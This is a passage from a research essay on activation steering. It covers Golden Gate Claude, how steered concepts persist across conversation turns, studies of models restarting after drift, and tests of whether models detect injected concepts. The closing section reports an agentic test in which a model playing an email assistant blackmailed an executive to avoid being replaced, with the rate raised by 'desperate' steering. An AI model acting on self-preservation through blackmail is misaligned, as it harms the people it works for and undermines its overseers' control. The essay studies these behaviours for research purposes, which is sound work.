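| Method of Xenos and colleagues | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Standard steering vector | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| RepE | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The model given the system prompt stayed fluent but gradually stopped mentioning the concept. The model with the standard vector mentioned it as often at the end as at the beginning, but its text degenerated into repetition.

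The material that the model had produced under steering must have caused that collapse. Xenos and colleagues added the vector at the same relative strength in every turn, so the push was no stronger at the end. The length of the conversation can't explain the collapse either, because the unsteered model was still fluent after 20 turns. The steered model may have copied loops from its earlier replies, or the altered cache may have disturbed it more as the cache grew. The researchers kept the cache from turn to turn and didn't test recomputing it without steering, so either the replies or the cache could be responsible.

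The exact fluency figures are somewhat uncertain. In a separate check on single replies, the language model's fluency grades correlated only weakly with those of human raters, at 0.19, and the humans were more lenient. But the fall from 65% to 13% is too large to attribute to strict grading, especially since repetition loops are easy to recognize.

The ten-turn test in *DIAL* (2026) better shows how much of a concept the text can carry from one turn to the next. DIAL is a small trained network attached to a language model, here Gemma-2-9B. It takes a written instruction that the language model never receives and sets how far to push the activations at each token. The test joined ten separate requests into one conversation and kept every reply in the context. It compared steering at every token with two methods that gave the concept only once. One used a prompt in the user's first message.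 The other used a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which took the concept from a line at the start of its first reply. Scores from 0 to 2 measure how strongly the concept appeared.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| LoRA with the concept named once | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

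Without any steering the score was 0.16, so by the tenth turn the two methods that gave the concept only once had lost almost all their effect. Each method's first reply was full of the concept, and the model could still read that reply when it answered the second request, but the concept carried over only weakly. When the researchers repeated the prompt in every message, the model still scored 1.27 at turn 10, so it could still express the concept late in a conversation.

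This counts against the idea that bridge-filled text alone would have kept the subject going. However, the models in this test may have taken the prompt in the first message to apply only to that request. They also began with just one bridge-filled reply to read, while riceissa's model had many.

The kind of follow-up probably also matters. In the 20-turn test, where each question built on the last reply, the prompted model still mentioned the concept in 71% of its replies at the end. In the DIAL test, the requests were separate, and the concept soon disappeared. The two studies differ in model, prompt and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive. riceissa's user kept asking about the bridge, which is closer to the 20-turn test. A user who asked for pelican names and then for a pretzel recipe would be closer to the DIAL test.

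Steering at every token also weakened in the DIAL test. Over turns 2 to 10, the concept score was 0.65 lower than when the researchers gave the model the same requests without the earlier turns. A fixed clamp might not have weakened like this, because DIAL's network computes each push from the activations and had been trained only on single replies. When the researchers trained it with earlier conversation turns before half the requests, the decline largely disappeared. DIAL's overall score, which also counts fluency and following the request, then stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 across all ten turns.

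Herbster and colleagues studied repetition more directly by having two copies of Llama-3.3-70B talk to each other. One copy played the user, unsteered. The other played an assistant with a system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive, while the researchers steered it towards honesty or compassion. The honesty test used 20 five-turn scenarios, and the compassion test used 40 ten-turn conversations.

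They measured repetition in two ways. The first is the share of sentences in a reply that are very similar in meaning to a sentence from an earlier turn, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 between numerical summaries of the two sentences. The second counts exact repeats of four-word sequences:

$$R_t = \frac{\left|G_t \cap \left(G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_{t-1}\right)\right|}{\left|G_t\right|}$$

G is the set of different four-word sequences in a reply, and R is the share of those in reply t that appeared in an earlier reply. Both measures tend to rise in any conversation because the amount of earlier text to match keeps growing. The researchers therefore compared the steered conversations with unsteered ones, where repetition also rose.

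All their steering methods kept the assistant honest or compassionate to the end of the conversation. Adding the same vector to every token caused the most repetition, and in the ten-turn conversations it also made the text steadily less coherent. Two selective methods, which steer a token only if its activation is on the wrong side of a threshold, caused less repetition. The better of the two caused about as much as there was from an unsteered honest assistant.

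The bridge clamp probably worked more like the uniform method, since clamping at the strength used in Anthropic's published example differs little from adding a fixed vector. If so, a long conversation with Golden Gate Claude should have become more repetitive than an ordinary one. riceissa's fifteen replies fit this loosely, though the user also kept asking for the same thing.

These tests suggest that the fresh clamp was the main reason the bridge kept coming up in the demo. The clamp could put the bridge into a reply without any earlier conversation, and in the DIAL test a concept faded quickly when only the text carried it forward. The earlier text more likely affected how the model wrote about the bridge, through stock phrases and repeated jokes. The tests don't show how much the altered cache added, because none of them changed only the cache.

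### Steering switched on or off partway

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, came closest to separating the things that could carry a steered behaviour from one turn to the next. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards emotional support and disclosure while it talked to an unsteered Mistral model that played a friend with a problem. Llama replied twice in each of about 1,100 conversations, and the researchers steered both replies, only the first, only the second, or neither. They ran a similar test with 515 price negotiations.

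Three people then rated a sample of replies from 1 to 5, without knowing which ones the researchers had steered.

| First reply | Second reply | Content quality | Naturalness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | Steered | 3.58 | 3.41 | 3.44 |
| Steered | Not steered | 3.22 | 3.88 | 3.37 |
| Not steered | Steered | 3.38 | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Not steered | Not steered | 3.06 | 3.19 | 3.08 |

Chebrolu and her or his colleagues are struck by the second row, where steering only the first reply gave the highest rating for naturalness.

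They call this "representational momentum", meaning that a steered direction persists through the model's attention to earlier context after the steering stops. The overall ratings are consistent with this. Steering the first reply raised them by 0.28 or 0.29, whether or not the second was steered, while steering the second raised them by only 0.07 or 0.08.

These differences could easily be chance. Each row is based on 10 to 38 rated items, and no comparison between rows was statistically significant. Raters also agreed with each other less on these conversations than on single replies, which the researchers attributed to uncertainty about which turn to judge. If some raters considered the whole exchange, a good first reply would have raised the rating even if nothing carried over to the second.

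The automatic measures give little support for momentum. About 78% of replies were positive in tone whether the researchers steered both replies or neither, so on that measure steering had no visible effect that could have persisted. In the negotiations, steering both of the buyer's turns gave much the same result as steering only the second. This suggests that steering the first turn added little when the second was also steered, although Chebrolu and colleagues point out that steering the second turn may already have produced the largest possible effect.

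Even a clear result would not have shown whether the cache or the text carried any effect into the second reply. The researchers stopped steering after the first reply but left its words in the conversation, and they ran no condition that removed those words or compared a kept cache with a recomputed one. They may have passed the conversation to Llama as fresh text for the second reply, as programs that let two models talk often do. In that case, the altered cache was already gone and only the words could have carried anything over.

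### An experiment that could separate the carriers

To measure each carrier's effect, researchers would have to vary all three independently. They could do this with an open model, such as the Llama model that Louapre steered with an Eiffel Tower feature.

The experiment would start with ten turns of conversation under the clamp, in which the user never names the bridge. An ordinary model's replies to the same messages would provide the neutral text. Running both conversations through the model with the clamp on and again with it off, and saving the cache each time, would give four histories. One would have neutral words and an altered cache, and another would have bridge-filled words and a clean cache. Continuing each history with the clamp on or off for all new tokens would make eight conditions.

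The new messages should include ordinary questions, such as a request for a soup recipe, and tasks in which the model could work toward the bridge over several steps. Planning a day trip on a fixed budget would do, especially if the user later rules out the most obvious route. The researchers would repeat each message many times, because replies can vary by chance.

The table lists what each view predicts. "Pursues" means the model changes its approach in order to reach the bridge, and "mentions" means only that the bridge appears in the answer.

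| Clamp on new tokens | Cache | Earlier text | Changed goal | Changed subject | Competing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Altered | Bridge | Pursues the bridge | Mentions it while doing the task | Mentions it, with some returns to the task |
| On | Clean | Bridge | Pursues the bridge | Mentions it while doing the task | More returns, if the cache was adding to the push |
| On | Altered | Neutral | Pursues the bridge | Mentions it, perhaps less often | More returns, if the text was adding to the push |
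| On | Clean | Neutral | Pursues the bridge | Mentions it, as in a new conversation | As in a new conversation |
| Off | Altered | Bridge | Still pursues the bridge | Mentions it where the text invites it | Returns to the task quickly |
| Off | Clean | Bridge | Pursues it only if the text states the aim | Mentions it where the text invites it | Returns to the task quickly |
| Off | Altered | Neutral | Still pursues the bridge | Few or no mentions | Does the task, with few or no mentions |
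| Off | Clean | Neutral | Ordinary replies | Ordinary replies | Ordinary replies |

The seventh row is the most informative. With the clamp off and no mention of the bridge in the text, only the altered cache could cause the model to mention it. Occasional mentions would show that the cache carries the concept. If the model also rearranged a day trip to include the bridge, and found another way to get there when the user ruled out the first, that would be much better evidence of a goal that persisted after the clamp was turned off.

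The changed-goal column rests on the assumption that the goal can outlast the clamp. If the goal were momentary, existing only while the clamp is on, the results in the lower four rows would be the same as for a changed subject. Researchers would then have to use the upper four rows to distinguish the two views. Since the bridge should come up in those rows under every view, they would need to look at what the model does to reach it.

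Counting mentions would be enough to compare the carriers themselves. Let p be the share of replies that mention the bridge in a given condition. With the clamp off, the separate contributions of the text and the cache are:

$$\text{text} = p(\text{clean cache, bridge text}) - p(\text{clean cache, neutral text})$$

$$\text{cache} = p(\text{altered cache, neutral text}) - p(\text{clean cache, neutral text})$$

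Suppose, with invented figures, that the bridge appears in 2% of replies when the history has neutral text and an unaltered cache, in 30% when only the text is about the bridge, and in 7% when only the cache is altered. The text then contributes 28 percentage points and the cache 5. If the two effects add up, a history with both should give about 35%. A result of 60% would mean each makes the other more effective, for instance because altered entries draw more attention to mentions of the bridge.

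An altered cache might also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the bridge. After the clamp is off, new tokens have ordinary activations but draw on keys and values computed from very unusual ones, a mixture that did not occur in training. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with a random direction of the same length. If replies get worse in both versions but mention the bridge only in the one where its feature was clamped, the researchers can distinguish general damage from a concept carried over in the cache.

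The same design could test a brief edit. Researchers would clamp the feature for a single reply or token early in the conversation, then follow the next ten turns with the clamp off. If mentions of the bridge stopped within a turn or two, the demo's long run of bridge replies would have depended on Anthropic applying the clamp at every token. If the mentions continued even with neutral text in place of the clamped reply, the cache would have carried the bridge much further than existing studies give reason to expect.

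## Whether the model noticed its own drift, and how

Golden Gate Claude broke off its apple pie recipe with "Whoops" just after writing a sentence about an orange bridge. On a text-based explanation, the model may have recognized that this sentence, now part of the text it was continuing, didn't fit the request, and responded as it might to an off-topic paragraph by anyone else. On an internal explanation, some part of the network may have detected the abnormal value of the bridge feature in the activations, and would have done so even if the reply had not yet mentioned the bridge.

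The demo can't separate these explanations, because the clamp and the bridge-filled text nearly always occurred together. Researchers have tested the two separately in other models. Some gave an unsteered model the off-topic text that a steered model had written. Others steered a model and asked it about the steering before it had written anything.

### Restarts in five open models

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, by Alex McKenzie and colleagues, has the most thorough measurements of models interrupting themselves. They define endogenous steering resistance (ESR) as recovery from irrelevant steering while the steering is still on. They asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate compound interest. During each reply, they boosted an unrelated SAE feature by adding a multiple of its direction at every generated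 token.

To make sure the boosted concept was off topic, the researchers excluded the 100 features most active in normal answers to each question. Where features had labels, they also dropped the more abstract half, because models find it hard to recognize abstract steering as abnormal. This made the models more likely to notice the steering. The Golden Gate Bridge, a very concrete concept, would presumably have passed the filter.

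Features need different steering strengths, so the researchers set the strength separately for each one. They looked for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, as scored by a judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku. Unsteered answers averaged about 91. Most steered answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so the average of 30 does not describe a typical answer.

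The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started over, with a phrase such as "Let me try again". Llama-3.3-70B did this in 7.4% of its 4,877 replies, and about half of those restarts (3.8% of replies) led to a better answer. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in under 1%. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. Because the test included only one model of that size, McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether its size, design or training made the difference.

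In one reply, Llama was explaining how to calculate probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart, so these models don't habitually start over on such questions. This is weak evidence about what they notice, because those replies contained nothing off topic.

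Restarts also depended on steering strength. Across the ten strengths tested, they were most common slightly below the calibrated level and rarer on either side. They were most successful at a somewhat weaker setting, where 83% improved the answer. This fits the prediction that a surviving task competes with the steering and overrides it more often when the steering is weaker.

The researchers took the features for Llama-3.3-70B from an SAE trained on layer 50 but added them at layer 33 of 80 because they found that this gave better results. They acknowledge that choosing a layer this way could introduce bias. To check that the effect didn't depend on SAE features, they built steering vectors from random Wikipedia articles. With these vectors, Llama restarted and improved in only ten of 278 replies, but that 3.6% is almost exactly the original rate.

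### Giving the off-topic text to an unsteered model

If a model restarts because of what it has written, it should also restart when its reply begins with the same words but steering is off. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by prefilling, which means placing text at the start of a model's reply and letting the model continue. They prefilled Llama-3.3-70B, with steering off, with the openings of its own steered, off-topic replies.

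| Condition | Replies | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, first 500 characters prefilled | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,100 characters prefilled | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,500 characters prefilled | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| Unsteered, first 2,000 characters prefilled | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout, nothing prefilled | Not reported | 2–3% | About 50% |

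The unsteered model restarted even though it had no disturbance to detect, so off-topic text is enough to cause a restart. A steered model might also use an internal signal, but the restart doesn't require one.

The finding that the unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one is less certain. The steered rate of 2–3% is well below the 7.4% in the main experiment. To get passages of up to 2,000 characters, the researchers had to use questions that had produced long off-topic replies, which excluded questions on which the model corrected itself early. They also kept only overall figures for the steered runs, so the two models can't be compared at each length. If the steered rate were 7.4%, the unsteered model's advantage would disappear at 500 characters and be modest at the other lengths.

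The difference in success is more convincing, because about half of the steered restarts succeeded in the main experiment too. A steered model has to write its second attempt under the same steering that disrupted the first, while an unsteered model only has to drop the subject.

### What keeps the second attempt on topic

A reply can drift off topic again after a restart while the steering continues. If it stays on topic, that might be simply because each sentence about probability makes another more likely. McKenzie and colleagues examined 447 episodes of recovery in Llama-3.3-70B to see how much this effect could explain.

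The comparison for each episode used three continuations, all written under steering. The first had no text before it. The second followed an on-topic passage by an unsteered model, cut to the same length as the text after the original correction. The third was the text that had followed the model's own correction. A simpler judge scored each continuation for relevance, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

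| What came before the continuation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage helped a good deal, but the model's own correction helped about twice as much. The share of the total gain that ordinary on-topic text can account for is:

$$\frac{30.4 - 8.7}{54.5 - 8.7} \approx 0.47$$

That leaves roughly half of the recovery unexplained. The researchers suggest that the model's own wording may be better context than a general passage. This seems likely, since "Wait, I made a mistake!" marks the earlier subject as an error, which a clean paragraph about probability doesn't do. Starting over might also activate other internal mechanisms. Or the model might be using the disturbance itself as information about what to suppress, which is the only one of these possibilities that would involve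 detecting the steering.

How the researchers selected cases may have enlarged the unexplained half. They define an episode of ESR as a restart that improved the answer. If all 447 episodes met that definition, the 54.5 comes from text already selected for being better, while the continuations of the matched passage were not selected that way. A fairer comparison would cut each reply just after the correction, let the steered model continue it several times, and include the restarts that failed.

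### Features linked to self-correction

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features inside Llama-3.3-70B that contribute to restarts. They paired each question with its own unsteered answer, then shuffled the answers so that a question about compost might come with an answer about Rubik's cubes. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs. They then steered the model as before while holding all 26 at zero.

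When the researchers removed 26 features, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, and successful ones from 3.8% to 2.8%. The quality of first attempts hardly changed. When they instead removed random features that were similarly active, the success rate was 4.2%, so the drop was not a general effect of switching features off. The 26 features seem to contribute to restarts, although most restarts happened without them.

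It's harder to say what the features do. Eight of the 26 were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones. The feature with the largest difference is labeled "Technical term definition transitions", and another near the top is for acknowledgments sections in academic papers. Automatic labels are often wrong, but these give little reason to think the set is a dedicated monitor.

A follow-up on 20 new questions was meant to show that the result wasn't specific to the original ones.

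| Features removed | Replies | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| The 18 more active on mismatched answers | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| The 8 more active on matching answers | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| All 26 | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The researchers describe these as reductions of 30–45% in ESR, but removing both groups together, all 26, lowered it by only 24%, which is odd if each group contributes. They take this as a sign of a more complicated circuit. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the counts are small. 5.0% of 239 replies is 12, and 2.9% of 240 is 7.

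Even a much clearer ablation result would not have favoured internal detection. The researchers found these features by showing the model mismatched text without steering, so the features may respond to any answer that doesn't fit its question. That would also explain their timing. In 146 successful recoveries, they were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary replies, and their activity began to change before the model wrote anything like "wait" but after it had written the off-topic text.

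### Asking a model to watch for drift, or training it to

A single instruction had a much larger effect than removing the features. The researchers added a sentence to each question telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed it was drifting. Llama-3.3-70B then restarted in 31.7% of replies, up from 7.4%, and did so successfully in 14.8%, up from 3.8%.

The instruction made the model start over more readily once it had gone wrong. First attempts were about as bad as before, and restarts were no more effective, with a little under half still succeeding. Many of the steered replies that continued without comment may therefore have contained errors that the model could have flagged, so a low restart rate is poor evidence that a model can't recognize its own drift.

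Training produced a similar split between trying and succeeding. McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write example answers in which it wandered off topic, for instance from fractions to Roman aqueducts, then admitted the mistake and started again. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these and normal answers. They excluded the text before each correction from the training loss so that the model wouldn't learn to wander.

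With more of these examples in its training, the steered model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model may have learned to say "wait" without learning to recover, or continued steering may limit how good any second attempt can be, whatever the training. The researchers tried only one training recipe and never trained the model while steering it.

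The final version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, claims less than the preprint of February 2026. In the preprint, the researchers called the 26 features "off-topic detectors" and presented the ablation as evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". They ran the prefilling test during peer review. In the final version, they call the features "self-correction-associated", decline to claim a clean monitoring circuit, and say that the restart can be explained without an internal monitor. The narrower claims are sensible, since the prefilling result makes the original claim about how restarts begin hard to defend.

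### Asking about an injected concept before it reaches the text

The apple pie reply helped to inspire a different experiment. According to Transformer, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic saw it and wondered whether a model that could recognize its own strange behaviour could also detect what had caused it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the resulting tests, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

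Lindsey took 50 random words and built a steering vector for each. He recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average activation for other words:

$$\mathbf{v}_w = \mathbf{a}(w) - \overline{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{other words}}$$

He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he started adding the vector just before the question and continued until the end of the reply.

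A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes a model that infers what has happened from its own words. Lindsey's example is a model that steering has made obsessed with something and that recognizes the obsession after a few sentences, much as Anthropic describes Golden Gate Claude.

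Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. Lindsey also tested Claude 3 Sonnet, but Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best. He adds that some older Claude models are reluctant to take part in such exercises, so a low score may partly reflect that reluctance.

To check whether a push in an arbitrary direction simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. He found no increase in yes answers. To check whether the model was claiming detections as an excuse to talk about the concept, he tried a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18% of 50 trials.

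Some of the failures resemble the bridge conversations. With "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. With "amphitheaters" injected in a late layer, it began to deny detecting anything, wrote the word mid-denial, then said "wait, that's odd" and reported the injection. At high strengths it could lose its sense of identity, and with "vegetables" injected it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. The same kind of edit produced all three results, so whether a model denies, detects or identifies with a concept may depend largely on the injection's strength and layer.

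The success rate also depended heavily on telling the model about injections in advance. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. The saved text of riceissa's conversation doesn't show anyone telling Golden Gate Claude that its activations had been changed.

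### Comparing a word with the activations before it

In another test, Lindsey examined how a model judges text already in its reply. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologized and called the answer an accident.

He repeated the test with the concept of bread injected while the model read the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then tended to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread only after the prefilled word, didn't have the same effect. So the model's judgment seems to depend partly on whether its earlier activations fit the word.

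This result is compatible with the prefilling experiment with Llama. Off-topic words can be enough to trigger a correction, while activations that already contain the topic make a correction less likely. This might help explain why steered Llama seemed to restart less often than unsteered Llama, although steering may also have made it harder for the model to write about anything else.

### Replications and criticisms

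Researchers have since repeated the injection test on open models. The Qwen and Llama figures below are the best single-layer rates and exclude incoherent replies, so they are not directly comparable with Lindsey's.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the right concept | False reports without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
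| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, at one strength | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The Qwen and Llama results come from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, in which Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts. They argue that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, and right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The right word may therefore appear only when continued steering pushes the model towards it, as the clamp pushed Claude 3 Sonnet towards the bridge.

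In some trials, the injection stopped at the end of the user's message. Qwen reported an injection almost as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the middle or later layers. In another test, the concept word, such as "Bread.", was prefilled as the model's reply to the explanation of the experiment. Without an injection, neither model treated this odd word as evidence that one had occurred. That is hard to explain if the models' reports come only from reading the conversation.

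Their controls also weaken the result. At many layers, steered Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported on its own state more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some real detection remains. But the margin is much smaller than the zero false reports suggest.

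The Gemma figures come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which traced detection through the model's layers. Soon after the injection, features called evidence carriers respond to many kinds of disturbance. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers. This is the best evidence that a model can contain mechanisms that detect a disturbance without relying on the text it has written.

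The ability to detect injections seems to depend on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. The base version of Gemma, which has had only that initial training, reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested a series of checkpoints from another model, OLMo, which first distinguished the two cases after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose to 7.3%, so models may often detect more than they report.

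Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it built the key-value cache for the first turn, so the steering could affect later processing only through the altered cache. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the cache still held information that identified the injected concept from a list. An altered cache can thus carry a concept past the end of the steering, which the long-conversation tests had not shown. This doesn't mean the model would bring up the concept without being asked. Results also varied with the prompt. A document encouraging introspection cut accuracy in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%, but raised it in Qwen.

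The most basic objection is that the models may not be detecting edits to their activations specifically. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell such an edit from a manipulation of their input. If so, the detection mechanism may respond to anything that doesn't fit its context, including a strange paragraph. Lindsey also suggests that detection might rely on a general check for anomalies. Such a check could have developed for ordinary text, since no model was trained with injected concepts.

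### Applying the results to Golden Gate Claude

The text-based explanation is enough to account for the "Whoops" in the apple pie recipe. The model wrote it straight after naming the bridge, as it would if it were reacting to its own words. The user had also ruled out the bridge in advance, and in Llama a warning about drift quadrupled the number of restarts. In the slur example, the condemnation likewise came after the abuse. A report of something odd before the bridge had come up would point to internal detection, but no known conversation contains one.

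The reply may not count as an ESR success, since that requires a second attempt better than the first, and the published excerpt contains none. The model's admissions in riceissa's conversation fall outside the measure because the user had already pointed out each lapse.

Llama-3.3-70B's rates can't serve as an estimate for Claude 3 Sonnet because the models in the ESR study differed so much from each other. Anthropic may also have used a steering strength outside the range where restarts are common.

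Anthropic's published procedure steered the tokens of the user's message as well as those of the reply, so the bridge feature was already very high before the model began to reply. If Claude 3 Sonnet judged its own words in anything like the way Opus 4.1 judged "bread", a mention of the bridge would have matched the earlier activations and seemed intended. This would make unprompted corrections rarer in the demo than in the Llama experiments, where the researchers steered only the generated tokens. But Lindsey found the effect strongest in the Opus 4 models, so it may have been slight in Claude 3 Sonnet.

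Clamping could also have made the drift harder to notice, because it kept the bridge feature equally high on every token. But the "Whoops" suggests that at least once the model could tell a sentence about the bridge from one about pastry.

A simple prefilling test could have shown whether the clamp contributed to that reaction. Someone could have given the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet the same request for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge, started its reply with the clamped model's text up to the San Francisco shoreline, and sampled many continuations. If it often wrote something like "Whoops", the clamp would be needed to explain the sentence about the bridge, but not the apology for it.

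## Whether steering changes what an agent pursues over later steps

Golden Gate Claude could only write replies. It had no tools and no multi-step task to complete, so a model that pursued the bridge as a goal would have had few chances to act differently from one that only kept talking about it. To tell the two apart, researchers need to edit a system's activations while it makes a series of choices. Several groups have now done this, with systems ranging from a small maze-solving network to Claude models working on code.

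### A maze network with a false cheese

The earliest of these experiments came out seven months before the bridge demo. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that takes a maze as input and outputs the next move. Other researchers had trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner.

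Mini and colleagues tried to predict which way the network would go in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point of the split, they were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network seems to have had two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

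At one layer about halfway through, the network's activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that maps onto the maze. Eleven of these channels peak where the cheese is. To check that they affect the agent's moves, the researchers replaced them with the same channels from another maze. The most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze's cheese was in a different place. It still changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little other information.

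The researchers then set one number in one channel to 5.5, at a spot with no cheese, and held it at that value for every move. The network often went to that part of the maze instead of the real cheese. Sometimes it did not go to the edited spot, much as the unedited network sometimes did not go to real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they took the direct path to each target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n moves along it:

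$$\bar{p} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

In small mazes, the probability of a correct move at each step averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. At those rates, the chance of making every move correctly on a ten-step path is only about 1% with one channel and just under 3% with eleven, though the network could still reach the target square after a detour. Squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese to a square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

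This is closer to Wentworth's idea of retargeting a search than anything in the bridge demo is. The researchers specified a place, and the network worked out the turns. But it had already learned to go to cheese, so they moved the target of an existing goal rather than creating a new one. The new target couldn't have outlasted the edit, because the activations depend only on the maze and the positions of the cheese and the agent. Once the researchers stopped the edit, the network would choose its next move as usual from wherever the agent was.

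### Planning the end of a line

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can prepare for a word it has not yet written. Anthropic illustrates this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". The second line has to rhyme and make sense, and Anthropic's researchers had guessed that the model wrote it without much forethought.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, planned rhymes ahead when writing couplets. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word there and injected a different one, the model wrote a line that led to the new word. The same edit at other positions had no effect.

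That last detail makes the result hard to explain as just a boost to one word. If the edit only made the new word more likely, it should have worked at least as well just before the end of the line. The edit also lasted for only one position, so it could affect the end of the line only through the key-value cache or the words written in between.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour in open models. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. Steering changed both the planned answer and the words leading up to it, so the preparation depended on the plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found the same kind of preparation in Qwen models, where a feature for "accountant" led to "an" instead of "a". But even the larger models in that study, with up to 14 billion parameters,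 seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets.

These experiments meet the preparation test for a goal, but only over a few words. The rhyme came from the user's request. The researchers changed which word would complete it, and the model adjusted the line to fit. A plan to reach the Golden Gate Bridge would have to last through many replies, tool results and changes of circumstance, which writing a line of verse doesn't involve.

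### Desperation and calm in agentic tests

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes steering in scenarios where the model could take consequential actions. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations as it processed the stories.

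In one set of tests, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across scenarios like this one. The rate rose when the researchers steered towards "desperate" and fell when they steered towards "calm". Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail.

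Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at moderate strength, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. This fits a change in temper much better than a stronger goal of avoiding replacement, because strengthening that goal alone should not have made the model give up its best means of achieving it.

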